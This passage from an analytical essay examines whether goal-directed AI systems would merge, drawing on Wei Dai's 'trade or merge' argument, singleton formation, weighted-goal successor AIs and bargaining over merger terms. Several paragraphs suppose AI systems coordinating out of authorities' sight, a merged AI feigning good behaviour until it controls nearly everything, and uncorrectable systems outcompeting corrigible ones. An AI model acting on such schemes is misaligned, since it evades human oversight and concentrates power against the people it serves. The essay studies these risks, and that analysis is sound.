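| Microsoft | OpenAI's models | Building in-house for some features |
| Microsoft | Revenue tied to OpenAI | Continued dependence |
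| DoorDash | Chinese open-weight models | Continued dependence, with quick replacement possible for most uses |
| Airbnb | Alibaba's Qwen models | Continued dependence on the models, but not on Alibaba |

Of these companies, only Cursor ended up with the same owner as a supplier it depended on. These few cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't show how often dependence leads to a merger. They do show that companies have several other options, and that a company is less likely to need a merger when it can download a model, pay for a rival's or afford to train its own.

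### From companies to AI systems with goals

People, rather than the AI systems, decided what to do in all these cases, including when Windsurf lost access to Claude and when Microsoft replaced OpenAI's models. The cases are evidence about how companies respond to dependence on a supplier, but they can't show what AI systems would do if they had their own goals and controlled their own resources.

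Dependent AI systems might differ from companies in ways that affect whether they merge. A shareholder who sells a company usually accepts money, because money is useful for almost any purpose, but an AI with goals for the distant future might insist on a say in what its successor will pursue. Employees keep their private aims after two companies merge, whereas AI systems might be able to change theirs. Competition law applies to companies that fear fines and courts, but AI systems might be able to cooperate without any authority noticing. Some of these differences would make mergers easier and others harder, so it's unclear whether AI systems would merge more or less often than companies.

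### Dai's argument for merging goals

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, started from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, which arise when managers and employees pursue their own interests instead of the owners'.

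AI systems might escape both kinds of cost. Dai imagined two of them building a third AI that would pursue a weighted average of their goals, then handing over all their information and property to it. If U₁ and U₂ are numbers that measure how good an outcome is by each system's standards, the new AI would try to maximise:

U = w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

The weight w, between zero and one, determines how much the first system's goals count in the new AI's combined goal. The two systems would need to check only once, during construction, that the new AI had this goal. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Afterwards there would be one agent, with nobody to bargain with or supervise. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

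This argument also applies to self-sufficient systems, which could gain by combining their resources. But dependent systems would have more to gain, because they trade more and each could demand better terms by threatening to withhold what the other needs. Merging their goals removes this hold-up problem more thoroughly than common ownership does, because it leaves no separate managers whose incentives could weaken.

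Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), partly in reply to Robin Hanson. Hanson had argued that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace with the same laws that protect human property. Dai objected that AI systems that merge their goals would not need laws among themselves, and so would have no reason to preserve them for our benefit.

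The second concerned AI systems that let people shut them down or change them, a property called corrigibility. Dai thought such a system could not merge with one that lacked the property or answered to different people. If merging gives a competitive advantage, corrigible systems might lose to systems that no one can correct. Developers would then have reason to worry about merging well before anything like a singleton was close.

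About six weeks later, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai described a route to concentration that does not require AI systems to combine different goals. Large companies have many advantages, but their coordination costs rise faster than their size. Ten people form 45 pairs that might need to coordinate, and a hundred people form 4,950. If every worker were a copy of one AI that served the chief executive, most of the costs of conflicting interests would disappear, and the company could grow much larger. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AI should not run the whole economy.

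Copies with identical goals would still need some coordination, because they would have to find out what the others were doing and divide the work. In this scenario, the company grows by replacing its suppliers with copies of its own AI, so those suppliers disappear without merging with anyone. This route is closer than Dai's other one to what companies already do when they build in-house.

### Can the partners trust the new system?

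Whatever current AI models pursue is spread across billions of numbers, rather than stored as a list of goals that someone could read out and average. Researchers can't yet reliably tell from those numbers what a model would do in every situation. Dai answers that a system might isolate the part of its network that encodes its goals. Systems that could do so would coordinate better than the rest and might outcompete them. This is possible, but it assumes that a system with cleanly separated goals would be about as capable as other systems, and nobody knows whether that is true.

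The better two AIs can trade, the more certain each must be that a merged AI would serve them both. Suppose an AI has resources worth 50 by its own standards. Trade would raise this to 65 and a merger to 70. If there is a probability q that the merged AI will secretly serve only the other partner, leaving the first with nothing, merging is worth (1 − q) × 70. This beats trading only if q is below about 7 per cent. If trade would raise the value only to 55, the AI could accept a risk of up to about 21 per cent. Better contracts and cheaper transactions between AI agents would therefore make them more cautious about merging.

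The partners could reduce the risk by building the new AI somewhere both can monitor and transferring their resources to it in stages. A partner that cheated early would then gain little. But staged transfers don't help if the new AI behaves well until it controls nearly everything, as a capable system might.

### Who gets how much

Even with perfect verification, the partners would have to agree on w, and their goals have no common unit. If one system multiplied all the numbers it assigns to outcomes by 100, its own behaviour would not change, because its relative preferences would stay the same. But the merged AI would give that system's goals 100 times as much importance. The partners would have to agree on a common scale first, and each would benefit from exaggerating its own numbers.

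A simple average can also leave one partner with nothing. Suppose a unit of resources produces either two units of what the first system wants or one unit of what the second wants, however much of each already exists. With equal weights, the merged AI would spend everything on the first goal, because that produces twice as much. It would switch entirely to the second goal if that goal's weight rose above two thirds. The partners could avoid this by guaranteeing each goal a share of the resources, or if each extra unit of what they wanted mattered less to them than the last. Dai's proposal is therefore incomplete without a rule for dividing the gains, and people have never agreed on a fair one.

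Unequal power makes the division more lopsided. Suppose two AI systems control resources worth 100 in total, and a fight would destroy 20. If the stronger system has a 90 per cent chance of winning the rest, it expects 72 from fighting, and the weaker one expects 8. Both would prefer a deal that gave the weaker system anything between 8 and 28 to a fight. If the stronger system could raise its chance of winning to 99 per cent by waiting, the weaker one would expect less than 1 from a fight and might have to accept that little. A leader that is still gaining strength may therefore prefer to postpone a merger, which gives the others a reason to seek one early or to join together against it.

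Dependence can improve the weaker system's terms. If the stronger one needs something that only its partner can provide, a fight might destroy that too. Suppose the fight would destroy 60 of the 100 instead of 20. The stronger system, with its 90 per cent chance of winning, would then expect only 36 from fighting, so the weaker one could bargain for up to 64. The weaker system loses this advantage once the stronger one finds a substitute. Microsoft's own models, for example, reduced its need for OpenAI's.

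Merging might also stop before it produced a singleton. Dai considered minds that cannot build a joint successor but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could agree to adopt the same combined goals, perhaps with a trusted third party checking that they had. As more minds joined, fewer outsiders would be left to do the checking. Once only two groups remained, there would be none, and the two might have to stay separate and trade with each other.
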